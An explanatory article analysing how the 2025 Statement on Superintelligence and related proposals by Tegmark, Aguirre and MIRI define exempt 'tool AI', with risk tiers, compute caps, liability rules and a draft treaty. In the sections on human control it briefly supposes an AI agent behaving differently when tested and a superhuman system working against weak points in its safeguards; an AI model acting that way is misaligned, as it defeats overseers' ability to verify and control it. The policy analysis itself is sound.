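# Tool AI exemptions in the 2025 calls to prohibit superintelligence

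## The 2025 calls and what they say about AI tools

A tool AI exemption allows other artificial intelligence (AI) under a proposed ban on superintelligence, in particular software meant to serve human purposes under human control. The best-known proposal for such a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published on 22 October 2025. FLI is a nonprofit in Campbell, California, that Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and three others founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It now works mainly on AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who does AI research, was its president when the Statement appeared. Aguirre was its executive director and has since become president and chief executive. Both want to ban superintelligence but also want more powerful AI for medicine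 and science. To write both aims into law, drafters would need to know which systems count as tools, and whether tools are a stable class at all.

### Basic concepts

A narrow AI system does one kind of job. Chess programs and software that picks out tumours on scans are narrow, however well they perform. A general-purpose system handles many kinds of job. The familiar examples are large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text and then produce text of their own. The Future of Life Institute's introductory page, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists poetry, dinner recipes and computer code as examples of what one model can write.

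Generality and independence are separate properties. A chatbot that answers a question and stops is general but passive. An agent pursues a goal over many steps with little human intervention. If told to repair a fault in a program, it might read the files, write a change, run the tests and try again until the tests pass. Both can use the same underlying model, and the difference may lie entirely in the surrounding software, called a harness, which gives the model a memory, connects it to other programs and runs it repeatedly.

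Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or outperforms people across a wide range of tasks. Aguirre uses the term more narrowly, for systems that are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence at once. Superintelligence lies beyond AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book popularized the term, used it to mean an intellect far above the human level in nearly every field that people care about. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in September 2025 that superintelligence might be five years away, according to *Piden poner fin al desarrollo de la superinteligencia artificial*, an AFP news agency report in Diario Extra.

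Developers train a model by having a computer adjust the billions of numbers inside it, little by little, until its outputs improve. Training computation is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, and each operation is a FLOP. (FLOP/s, operations per second, measures how fast a computer works.) Models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. Regulators can also count training computation before anyone knows what the finished model can do, so draft rules often use it as a stand-in for capability.

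### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* consists of one operative sentence, thirty words long, under a paragraph headed "Context". It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", not to be lifted until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientists also broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably". Scientific consensus alone would therefore not end the ban. Because the ban would apply to development, a company could not comply by building a superintelligence and keeping it off the market.

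The sentence does not specify who would enforce the ban, in which countries, or with what penalties. It also does not name a body that could declare a consensus or a way to measure buy-in. Some signatories regard this as a strength. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes the purpose as creating common knowledge, so that people who oppose a rush to superintelligence can see how many others do. He thinks the detailed policy can come afterwards. The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that any working version of the ban would look much less attractive than the sentence.

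The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for work that underlies modern AI, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the papal adviser Paolo Benanti, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and the former Irish president Mary Robinson also signed. So did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, a newsletter from the month of the launch, also mentions signatories who are researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

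That newsletter put the count at almost 65,000. The Statement's site later showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. If the two figures are comparable, about nine in ten signatures arrived in the first weeks. FLI's introductory page on AI gives 134,015, with no explanation of the difference. The count on the Statement's site is safer to use.

### Where the tools appear

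The word "tool" does not appear in the operative sentence. It appears twice in the context paragraph, where Future of Life Institute staff wrote that "Innovative AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity" and then that companies are pursuing superintelligence "alongside tools". The second phrase implies that tools and superintelligence are separate products, and that a company could give up superintelligence and still make tools. That separation is much harder to make if tools are an earlier stage in the development of superintelligence.

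Strictly, then, the Statement exempts nothing, because it proposes no rule against AI short of superintelligence. An agent that runs unsupervised for a week would be as unrestricted as a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as long as it stayed below the superhuman level. An obedient question-answering system that reached that level would be banned, whatever its makers called it. The operative sentence bases the ban on capability and contains no test of purpose or control, which the word "tool" would suggest.

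FLI was more explicit in its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which was issued for the October 2025 launch but is now dated 27 March 2026 on FLI's site. According to the release, the signatories do not want to slow AI development. They want innovation through "controllable AI tools that solve specific problems in health, energy, education, and beyond". This is partly a reply to an old accusation. *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* (TAG24, from AFP) reports that critics in Silicon Valley and the White House accuse FLI of a "doomerism" that would slow innovation and let China pull ahead. Tegmark gave the same reply when he told AFP that a person can favour more powerful AI tools, for instance to cure cancer, and still oppose superintelligence.

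The press release is weaker evidence than the Statement of what the signatories collectively believe, because they signed the Statement, whereas FLI's staff wrote the release. Unlike the Statement, the release also specifies that the tools should be controllable and solve specific problems. Read literally, those words exclude much of existing AI. A general-purpose chatbot, for example, is not a superintelligence, but it does not solve a specific problem either. The Statement would not prohibit such systems, but the release does not recommend them.

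### What individual signatories want

FLI published comments from some of the signatories with the release, and the comments describe different policies. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, comes closest to FLI's own position. He wants people to "rapidly develop powerful AI tools" and rejects "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". He does not say what he would think of a machine that fits only part of that description, such as a smarter-than-human system with no autonomy. The historian Yuval Noah Harari also recommends "controllable AI tools". Both men call superintelligence "completely unnecessary", so they seem to see tools as a lasting substitute for it. Moore adds that creating it would be immoral, an objection that a scientific consensus on safety would not obviously remove.

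The claim that superintelligence is unnecessary needs an argument, and the Future of Life Institute has since offered one for cancer. In *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, Emilia Javorsky, a physician who directs the institute's Futures Program, argues that the complexity of biology, poor data and bad incentives hold back a cure more than a lack of intelligence does. If she is right, patients would lose less from a ban than the companies suggest. But the same obstacles would limit AI tools, so her argument is also a reason to expect less from them.

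The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt wants "specific AI tools" that help to cure diseases and strengthen national security. He objects to AI that imitates humans, grooms children and earns money from advertising, which he says is what the companies really mean by superintelligence. But a company could do all of this with a chatbot of ordinary ability, so the Statement would not stop it. National security is also an awkward purpose for a category that advocates associate with safety, since FLI's introductory page on AI warns that a military could lose control of a system designed to do harm.

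Russell's argument hardly depends on the category of tool AI. He wrote that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement of adequate safety measures for a technology whose own developers see a significant chance that it will cause human extinction. On that reading, developers could build a superintelligence with adequate safety measures, and being a tool would make no difference to whether a system was allowed. Bengio likewise did not present tools as the alternative. He wrote that, "to safely advance toward superintelligence", we need a scientific account of how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", and he asked for the public to have a much stronger say.

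These remarks are short and were written for publicity, so none of them should be read as a full doctrine. Still, Moore and Bengio probably could not have signed a longer text together without settling whether superintelligence should be avoided or reached carefully. The sentence they did sign is compatible with both views, partly because it leaves open what people should build in the meantime.

### Two definitions of superintelligence

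The ban has no separate clause for tools, so which tools it allows depends only on the definition of superintelligence. FLI gave two definitions on the same day. In the context paragraph, superintelligence is AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In the press release, Hardin defined it as AI capable of "outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". The second definition drops "significantly" and replaces "essentially all" with "most", and each change brings more systems under the ban.

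If there were 100 cognitive tasks, a system that narrowly beat the best human at 60 of them and trailed at the other 40 would be a superintelligence under the press release's wording, since 60 is most of 100 and the size of the margin does not matter. Under the context paragraph's wording it would stay legal, because it would beat humans at too few tasks and by too little. A plausible example is a research assistant that surpasses every specialist at mathematics, programming, reading the literature and interpreting data, but negotiates badly and cannot manage a project that runs for months. Many people would call that a powerful tool for science. Whether the press release's definition would forbid it depends on how many separate tasks one counts inside "mathematics" or "programming", and there is no agreed list. Neither definition would forbid a chess program or a tumour detector. The systems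 that could be forbidden are broader, and broad ability is a large part of what makes an AI useful to a scientist.

The definition that leaves more room for tools also has a drawback, because a developer could stay outside it by leaving a few obvious weaknesses in a system, and those need not be the weaknesses that matter for safety. Jeffrey Ladish, another signatory, took "essentially all cognitive tasks" to mean AI that can out-think people in "all strategic domains", including persuasion, hacking, research and politics. Mowshowitz quotes him with approval. But a system that had only those abilities and did poorly at everything else might not meet the definition Ladish was explaining. Neither wording mentions autonomy or human control, the features that Moore objects to and that FLI praises tools for handling properly.

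The context paragraph is the better guide to what people signed, because it appears on the same page as the sentence, while the version in the release may only be a press officer's paraphrase. Journalists loosened the definition further. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* described the target as AI that surpasses humans "at many tasks", a standard that a collection of ordinary programs could meet. A legislature would have to pick one wording, and its choice would determine whether the ban covered the strongest general-purpose systems.

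### Before and after the Statement

FLI's earlier open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023), was blunter. It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and more than 30,000 people signed it. In March 2025 Aguirre published an essay, *Keep the Future Human*, which FLI's podcast notes describe as arguing for building "Tool AI" instead of AGI. AGI is a lower bar than superintelligence, so the Statement that followed in October would forbid less than Aguirre had proposed. In 2026 FLI talked about tools more often and attached more conditions to them. When it launched the advertising campaign Protect What's Human in February, it told The National (2026) that its vision was "pro-human" and not anti-technology. FLI's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles that a coalition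 of unions, churches and advocacy groups announced in March, opens with praise for "trustworthy and controllable AI tools". It repeats the Statement's ban but requires scientific consensus only that superintelligence "can" be done safely, not that it "will" be. It also contains rules for systems well short of superintelligence, including an off-switch for powerful AI and review before development for highly autonomous systems that are not obviously controllable. In May, on the FLI podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, Aguirre argued for purpose-built tools with legal liability and limits on access. On 24 September, after a week of speeches on AI at the United Nations, Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) again promised "controllable AI tools" for science and medicine. It also asked every country, without naming an exception for tools, to halt recursive self-improvement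 (AI that builds better AI) and to require licences under which companies would guarantee, before development and again before release, that their systems are controllable and safe.

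## How the advocates define a tool

Tegmark and Aguirre define a controllable AI tool differently. Tegmark mostly defines it by result, as AI that people can control and whose maker can demonstrate that control. Aguirre mostly defines it by properties, as a system that lacks at least one of autonomy, generality and intelligence. FLI's publicity defines it by purpose, as AI that solves a specific problem. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, clearly qualifies under all three definitions, and the advocates often cite it. Whether general-purpose chatbots and agents qualify depends on the definition.

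### Tegmark: AI that people can control

Tegmark's earliest scheme had no category called tools. In his *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (2023), for a Senate forum on AI, he sorted AI into narrow systems, controllable general-purpose systems and uncontrollable systems. A controllable general-purpose system could be as proficient as the brightest human minds, and better than them in some domains. Uncontrollable systems "far exceed human capacity across virtually all cognitive tasks", and he held that people therefore could not, by definition, understand or control them. He thus classed systems as controllable or not by their capability, which left no place for a system that is no cleverer than its users but that they still cannot control. He also treated existing general-purpose AI as controllable, writing that the first two categories had already brought advances in medicine, transport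 and other fields.

A year later, Tegmark had adopted the word "tool" and dropped the capability threshold. *The Hopium Wars* (2024), his essay against racing China to AGI, defines tool AI as "AI that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals". He wanted countries to go "full steam ahead" with every AI tool that meets national safety standards. His examples include autonomous driving and customized education. He also counts today's military AI, arguing that commanders do not want to lose control of their technology, though this is weak evidence that they have control of it.

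In the discussion under the essay, a reader whom Tegmark calls Gordon raised the long-standing arguments that tool AI is no safer than other AI. Tegmark replied that he had defined tool AI "specifically as controllable". AI without a quantitative guarantee of control would fail the safety standards, and the law would prohibit its release. His model is engineering, where, according to the essay, regulators approve a jet engine if its failure rate is below 0.0001% (one in a million) per hour, and a nuclear reactor if its meltdown risk is below the same figure per year.

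The definition does not limit how independently a system may act. One commenter objected that most people who hear "tool" think of a hammer, which does nothing on its own, whereas Tegmark's wording would include agents that operate independently as long as somebody could control them in some unspecified sense. The definition could also include AGI. Tegmark writes that AGI does not "currently" meet it, because nobody knows how to control AGI, and that companies could make great profits once they work that out. In the comments he imagines the United States and China continuing with "increasingly powerful yet controllable tool AGI". On this view, any kind of system could become a tool if its developers learned to control it.

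For Tegmark, control has to cover the users too. A commenter named Tamsin pointed out that a benign assistant might produce catastrophic code in response to a single request. Tegmark answered that reasonable standards would ban fully unrestricted superassistants and allow more limited ones. Elsewhere in the thread, he compared hazardous tools to plastic explosives, where the law limits who may use them and how. So a system could obey every instruction and still fail his test, because some instructions would come from people who mean harm.

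### Aguirre: at most two of three properties

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre observes that only humans currently have all three properties to a high degree. He calls this combination the triple intersection and wants to keep machines out of it. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter on the Keep The Future Human site, he calls most of what lies outside it Tool AI. The least troublesome of these systems have only one of the properties. Examples are a bot that bids in auctions, a small language model, and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. Systems with two properties are more useful and riskier, and Aguirre expects them to need "major efforts to manage".

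Aguirre describes tools as not inherently unsafe, which is a weaker claim than calling them safe. He compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. A chainsaw can cut off a leg, but the danger lies in how someone handles it, and training, guards and rules about who may buy one all help. A tiger may be gentle for years and is still dangerous, because it acts for itself. The comparison works well for systems that wait for instructions, but less well for a self-driving car or a trading bot, which also qualify as tools by Aguirre's count. These act on their own for as long as they are running, though only in a narrow field.

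How much autonomy is too much? A policy paper from the month before Aguirre's essay, the Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), offers working tests for each property:

- Strong autonomy means performing tasks of many steps, or complex actions in the real world, without significant human oversight. Self-driving cars and trading bots have it, and GPT-4 does not.
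- Strong generality means a wide range of tasks, including some for which nobody deliberately trained the system, and a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 has it. AlphaFold and self-driving cars do not.
- Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks a system does best and, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold has it, and so does o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had recently announced. GPT-4 does not.

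Tegmark seems to have adopted the same scheme by November 2025, when he spoke at Web Summit in Lisbon. According to Web Summit's summary of the talk, *The 95% AI*, he called the properties "superpowers" and said that controllable tools have one or two of them. Web Summit generated the summary with AI from an automatic transcript, so it is poor evidence of his exact words. The gist is probably right, since it closely matches FLI's paper.

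A regulator would find it much easier to count properties than to judge a proof of control, but the count is coarse. GPT-4 is strong only in generality. In a harness that let it work unsupervised for days, it would arguably be strong in autonomy too, but with only two strong properties it would still be a tool. It would also be an error-prone agent that could do a good deal of damage with access to a bank's computers. A model of expert ability in the same harness would have all three properties and would not count as a tool, even though it acted no more independently than GPT-4. Aguirre describes independence of action as a spectrum "from passive tools to autonomous agents" and says that his categories are points on continuous scales. He also concedes, in a footnote to the Keep The Future Human chapter, that pushing hard on any one property tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult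 to build a very general and capable system that can't easily be made autonomous.

The count also leaves a gap between tools and superintelligence. An autonomous, general agent that only matches experts is not a tool, but the Statement would not ban it either.

### What human control requires

In addition to the count, Aguirre requires controllability. He says that Tool AI can be extremely capable and still avoid the triple intersection if engineers make it controllable to a degree that matches its capability. The Keep The Future Human chapter divides "meaningful human control" into two requirements. First, the system should be designed so that people are deeply and centrally involved in what it does and do not hand key decisions over to it. Second, to the extent that the system is autonomous, there must be guarantees that limit what it can do. Aguirre defines a guarantee as "a number characterizing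 the probability of something happening" together with a reason to believe the number.

Justifying the number is harder than stating it. Suppose a developer claims that an agent will exceed its permissions in fewer than one task in a million, and tests the agent to support the claim. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. For 95% confidence in a rate below one in a million, the developer therefore needs about three million trials without a failure, and the trials must resemble real use. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Tegmark raises a related worry about AGI in his comments, warning that a superhuman mind might actively work against weak points in its safeguards.

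Mathematical proof would avoid the need for sampling, and both men hope for it. Tegmark described how this might work in a talk at the November 2024 Web Summit, which Nextgov covered in *‘Team Human’ vs. AI*. People would write a specification for a tool, and a powerful but untrusted AI would then write the tool's code and a proof that the code meets the specification. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so people would not have to understand the code or trust the AI. However, that AI would have no guarantee of its own, so it would not be a tool by Tegmark's definition, and it is unclear on what terms a developer could run it.

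Aguirre says that central human involvement is already "the character of most current AI systems". His demand for a number becomes stricter as autonomy increases, so it would apply weakly or not at all to a chatbot that only answers questions. Tegmark wants a number before any release, and no developer has one for a general-purpose chatbot. The same products would therefore satisfy Aguirre's main requirement but be illegal to release under Tegmark's. It is also unclear how developers could produce a number. Aguirre himself writes that general-purpose AI, as developers now build it, is unpredictable "in practice and even in principle", both in the range of things it does and in its particular answers.

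One could try to reconcile the two by treating human involvement as the reason to expect low risk. A chatbot that can only produce text cannot move money or delete files unless a person acts on what it writes. This limits the harm it can do directly, but not the harm from bad advice that people follow. Involvement also depends as much on the user as on the design. A programmer using a coding assistant can review every suggestion, or leave the decisions to the same product by pasting in its code unread.

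Aguirre says AI had been tool-like partly by design but "largely because these systems have simply not been competent enough" for people to trust them with complex actions. Writing in March 2025, he noted that companies were already shifting their attention to autonomous agents. If the systems' incompetence kept people in charge, better models will weaken the first requirement and make the second urgent.

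### AI for specific problems

FLI usually gives less detail than this when it addresses the public. Hardin's phrase about specific problems in the press release follows a looser one in FLI's *Our Position on AI* (2024), which favours AI "built to solve real human problems". Even the more technical paper on safety standards argues that developers could capture almost all the benefits people expect from AGI by building Tool AI for specific problems. None of these texts explains how specific a problem has to be. Predicting the shape of a protein is clearly a specific problem. Curing cancer can be described as one too, though it involves biology, chemistry, clinical trials and a great deal of organization. A machine that could do all of that might well have Aguirre's three properties at once, and a definition based on purpose alone would still count it as a tool.

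Purpose may still be useful, because measuring risk usually requires knowing the intended use. Tegmark notes that American drug approval requires percentages for benefits and side effects. Those figures mean little until one knows which illness the drug is for. A company can measure how often a tumour detector misses tumours, but a chatbot that drafts letters, writes programs and answers medical questions has no single error rate. A narrow purpose could therefore make Tegmark's guarantee obtainable in practice, although it would not by itself show that a system is under control.

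### The case of an expert chatbot

A chatbot that matches human experts in most fields but only answers questions is a tool when judged by its properties, because it is general and intelligent but not autonomous. The Keep The Future Human chapter explicitly welcomes such systems, which it calls "smart and general passive 'oracles'".

Under the glossary in the full essay, however, the chatbot may be too capable to be a tool, even if it never takes an action. Aguirre describes Tool AI there as a combination of narrow AI, "guaranteed control" and general-purpose AI that is "human-competitive", which he explains as roughly average human level and sometimes better. He has a higher grade, "expert-competitive", for general systems that perform most tasks as well as experts, which he also calls partial AGI. He gives o3 with additional software as a possible example.

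Tegmark's definition excludes the chatbot for a different reason: nobody can supply the required guarantee. A commenter on *The Hopium Wars* raised this with him, using OpenAI's reasoning model o1 as an example. The commenter did not see how anyone would build confident quantitative guarantees for o1, let alone its successors, and asked whether the West should therefore abandon that whole line of technology. The commenter thought calling o1 a tool instead was "a bit of a stretch".

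A definition based on purpose leaves it unclear whether a chatbot is a tool, because each question a user types may be a specific problem even if the chatbot as a whole has no specific purpose.

If lawmakers used Aguirre's count, the exemption would cover the most capable chatbots as long as they stayed passive, whereas Tegmark's test would exclude those chatbots until someone found a new way to prove them safe. Excluding them would be a far stricter policy than a ban on superintelligence, and people who signed the Statement did not agree to it.

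### Is the definition circular?

Another commenter on Tegmark's essay argued that defining tool AI as, in part, AI "that we can control" begs the question. If every tool is controllable by definition, the claim that tools are controllable is true but doesn't help a developer decide whether a particular system is a tool. The commenter accepted that control is easy to show for something like AlphaFold, which operates in a very narrow domain. But experts disagree about the risk of an assistant that manages people's daily tasks, and the definition doesn't settle that disagreement. The commenter who brought up hammers made a similar complaint, that "tool AI" is a new name for what the field already calls safe, aligned or controllable AI.

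The circularity most weakens the argument about benefits. Tegmark says that tool AI can accomplish almost everything people are currently excited about using AI for, which is a substantive claim that could be false. To support it, he lists applications such as self-driving cars and customized education without asking whether the systems behind them have a guarantee. When someone asks about danger, he narrows the term to systems that do have one. Both claims hold only if the useful systems and the guaranteed systems are largely the same, and nobody has shown that a general-purpose AI tutor would have a guarantee.

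Tegmark answers that other industries work this way. The term "approved medicine" covers any drug that has passed the regulator's test, whatever its chemistry, and the company has to produce the evidence. Tegmark drew the comparison with aviation and medicine in his Senate statement, and he contrasted AI companies with drug companies again in January 2026, at a World Economic Forum session summarized in Digital Watch's *Town Hall* (2026).

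This seems right as a reply to the logical complaint. A law can define what it allows by a standard, and drug regulation isn't empty just because approved drugs are, by definition, the ones that passed. But the claim that tools are safe then becomes a promise that regulators will approve only safe systems, rather than a fact about an existing class of software.

The comparison also needs a test that works. Engineers agree on what an engine failure is and can count the failures. One commenter doubted that anything similar is possible for AI, and likened a reliability score for an AI system to a score for your uncle's honesty. That is too pessimistic about narrow systems, since anyone can count a self-driving car's accidents per mile. The objection is stronger for a general chatbot, because there is no agreement even on which events to count. The Future of Life Institute mentions "many promising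 approaches" to quantitative guarantees, but a regulator would need a working method to approve or reject a product.

Timing is also a problem, because a drug regulator judges a product that already exists, while the Statement would prohibit development. A company cannot submit test results for a system it has not built. Tegmark recognizes this and compares AGI to bioengineering work that could cause a pandemic, where safety rules cover development as well as the finished product. Under a rule like that, officials would have to predict from a plan whether the result would be controllable. Aguirre's properties help here because a developer usually knows in advance whether it is trying to build something general or something that acts alone.

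FLI's paper on safety standards combines the two approaches. It defines Tool AI as AI that people can control "with an assurance level commensurate with its Risk Tier". The required assurance rises with the number of strong properties a system has, from an audit for AlphaFold to a quantitative guarantee for o3. This is the most usable of the definitions, because developers can at least learn from it what kind of evidence they need. Oddly, though, a system with all three properties would count as Tool AI if its maker could formally prove that people can control it, even though the same paper describes AGI as a replacement for humans "rather than tool". Such a system would still not be Tool AI by Aguirre's count.

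## Which systems the written proposals would allow

The *Statement on Superintelligence* sets no thresholds, so it cannot settle whether a particular system would be legal. Two longer proposals set them. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* includes caps, liability rules and licences. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025, a month after the Statement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the Statement and offers the treaty as "what such a prohibition could look like in practice".

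Both proposals would barely affect programs like AlphaFold, but they differ on general-purpose models. Aguirre's scheme would let a company keep training larger chatbots, and even build AGI if it could show that the AGI was safe. The treaty would let a company keep using its existing models but not train new ones of the same size. The two limits on training differ by a factor of 1,000.

### Five risk tiers

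Aguirre sorts AI systems into five tiers by how many of three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) they have in strong form and, at the top, by how much computation they use.

- RT-0 covers systems that are weak in all three properties. Their developers have no special duties.
- RT-1 covers systems that are strong in one property. Training needs no permission. Depending on the risk and the use, the developer may need national authorities to approve a safety case before release, meaning a documented argument that the risk stays below a stated level.
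- RT-2 covers systems that are strong in two. The developer must register with a national authority before training. Release requires an approved safety case and independent audits, in which testers attack the system both from outside and with access to its internal workings.
- RT-3 covers AGI, which is strong in all three. A national authority must approve a safety and security plan before training starts. For release, the developer must guarantee a limit on the risk of major harm and meet a list of specifications, including an off-switch that nobody can remove, alignment with human values and robustness to malicious use.
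- RT-4 covers any model that exceeds 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP/s in operation. Both training and release are illegal until countries agree to lift the cap.

RT-4 is the only tier with an outright prohibition. A company could therefore build a full AGI below the caps if the authority approved its plan, even though the essay argues against building AGI. Aguirre expects heavy liability to make companies hold back until they can make AGI trustworthy and controllable, and he wants judges to be able to order a halt if it doesn't. He adds in a footnote that it would be wise to forbid some intrinsically dangerous kinds of development, such as AI that replicates itself or improves itself autonomously, but the tiers contain no separate rule for these.

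RT-4 also has no exception for tools. The cap applies to "any AI model output", so a protein model that took 2 × 10^27 FLOP to train would be as illegal as a general agent trained with the same amount of computation. At present this has little effect on tools. By Aguirre's figure, AlphaFold used a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4.

Below the caps, much depends on the exact wording of the tests. The test for strong autonomy also covers a system that "can easily be made to" work without oversight. An expert-level reasoning model sold as a passive chatbot therefore belongs in RT-2 if it is hard to turn into an agent. If anyone can do it with an ordinary harness, the model belongs in RT-3, and its maker needed approval before training it. Whether the conversion is easy is an empirical question, and the answer could change after release if somebody writes a better harness.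 Aguirre gives no exemption to models that anyone can download, and he tells regulators to assume that users will remove any safeguard they can. A developer could not make a downloadable model passive just by training it to refuse long tasks.

The tiers sometimes reflect a system's ability more closely than its danger. A self-driving car is autonomous and narrow, which suggests RT-1. But a car that drives as well as an expert also meets the test for strong intelligence, which moves it up to RT-2 and requires more paperwork. Aguirre's lists include MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and video games, as an example of both strong generality and strong intelligence, so it would be in RT-2 with the expert chatbot.

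A more serious problem is that the intelligence test could miss a dangerous specialist. A general system counts as strong in intelligence only if it matches experts across a broad range of tasks. Aguirre expects that developers working under a cap would spend perhaps half their computation on general training and the rest on a few specialities, producing "super-human narrow capability backstopped by near-human general intelligence". Read literally, his test would count that model as weak in intelligence. If it were also passive, it would be placed in RT-1 with GPT-4, even if one of its specialities was finding ways to break into computers.

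Aguirre makes an exception that could cover such cases. He thinks especially risky uses deserve more scrutiny than the count of properties implies. For example, an expert AI system for virology "should probably go in a higher tier" even if it is narrow and passive. By the count alone, it would be in RT-1, and its developer would not have to tell anyone about the training. The exception is sensible, but it weakens the idea that a tool is safe because it lacks certain properties, since a virology system that works on specific problems and acts only when asked could still help a user start a pandemic.

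### Safe harbours from strict liability

Licensing takes years to set up, so Aguirre would begin with liability. Developers of AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable would have to pay for any harm it does, whether or not they were at fault. All the companies responsible would be liable and would have to divide the cost among themselves. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

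Any one of five safe harbours would return a developer to ordinary liability, under which the victim has to prove fault:

- The system is small, with computation at least ten times below both caps.
- It is weak, roughly meaning below expert level at its intended tasks.
- It is narrow, with a fixed and limited set of tasks for which its makers specifically designed and trained it.
- It is passive, and would remain very limited in its ability to act alone even after modest modification.
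- It comes with a guarantee of safety, security and control, either a proof or an analysis showing negligible expected harm.

These are the closest thing in the scheme to an explicit exemption for tools. A developer would normally claim one by submitting a safety case to an agency or an accredited auditor. For a small system, credible estimates of its computation would be enough.

That makes small size the easiest exemption to claim and probably the least reliable. The ceiling for training could be as high as 10^26 FLOP, while DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote. A company could put a model of that size in a harness and sell an autonomous, general agent that still counted as small. Regulators could set a lower ceiling, because the wording "at least" ten times allows it, but they would have to keep lowering it as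 training became more efficient.

### Counting the computation

To apply the caps to an output, Aguirre counts all the earlier computations whose results could have changed it, a set he calls the compute causal graph. It includes preparing the data, training and fine-tuning the model, and producing the answer itself. If another AI produced some of the data, the computation behind that AI counts as well, and so on back to the point where a person significantly changed the material. Trial models that people examined and discarded don't count.

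This rule deals with distillation, a common technique in which developers train a small model on the answers of a large one. Suppose a company uses 10^23 FLOP to distil a medical adviser from a model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The adviser may run on a single cheap computer, but Aguirre counts it at 5.001 × 10^26 FLOP. That is too much for the small-system safe harbour, so the company would have to show that the adviser is narrow or passive instead. Without the rule, a developer could transfer most of a large model's ability to a small one and report only the compute used for distillation.

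The accounting is harder to apply to ordinary training data. Much recent text on the web comes from chatbots, often with little human editing, and a developer who collects billions of pages cannot trace which model, if any, wrote each one. If an AI wrote part of the training software, that AI's computation would seem to count too, since different software would have produced a different model.

The cap also conflicts with Aguirre's own recommendation that developers join limited components into composite systems that people can monitor. Under his definition, the training computation of every network in a composite counts toward the total for its output. Two independently trained models of 5 × 10^26 FLOP each would together reach the cap of 10^27. Adding a third model to check the others for errors would make the system illegal, although each model would be legal alone and the checker would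 presumably make the system safer.

To stop AI from operating too quickly, Aguirre would cap its speed at 10^20 FLOP/s. He equates 10^18 FLOP/s with roughly 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the cap corresponds to about 100,000. A computer running at that speed would take 10^7 seconds, or 116 days, to perform 10^27 operations. How the cap applies to a popular chatbot is less clear. Aguirre approximates a model's speed by the total speed of the cluster that runs it. A chatbot might need more than 100,000 chips to serve all its customers, which would make it illegal under this approximation even if no single conversation ran unusually fast. Regulators could avoid this by counting each conversation separately, but they would then have to decide how to treat many copies of a model working on the same project.

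For enforcement, Aguirre proposes chips that stop working unless a remote "governor" renews their permission. Developers would report every model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s, at first with good-faith estimates and later with cryptographic records attached to each output. The hardware could enforce the caps by counting operations, but it could not distinguish a protein model's operations from a general agent's, so people would still have to judge what a system can do to assign it a tier.

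### The MIRI draft treaty

The treaty has lower limits and fewer categories. It bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. Owners may continue training a model that existed before the treaty, using up to 10^23 additional FLOP.

Existing models would stay in use. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, and point out that nobody could withdraw the many that people have already downloaded. They deliberately set the limit below the state of the art because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and they consider a limit that is too high much worse than one that is too low. Their precedent is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

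Unlike the Statement, the treaty expressly provides for exemptions. Its technical agency may authorize carve-outs for "safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology", and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. A carve-out can permit supervised training above 10^24 FLOP, or create a presumption of approval for training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but developers have no right to approval. The agency answers to an Executive Council that starts with two members, the United States and China, and either could veto a carve-out. A hospital group in either country that wanted to train a very large diagnostic model would therefore need the other country's consent.

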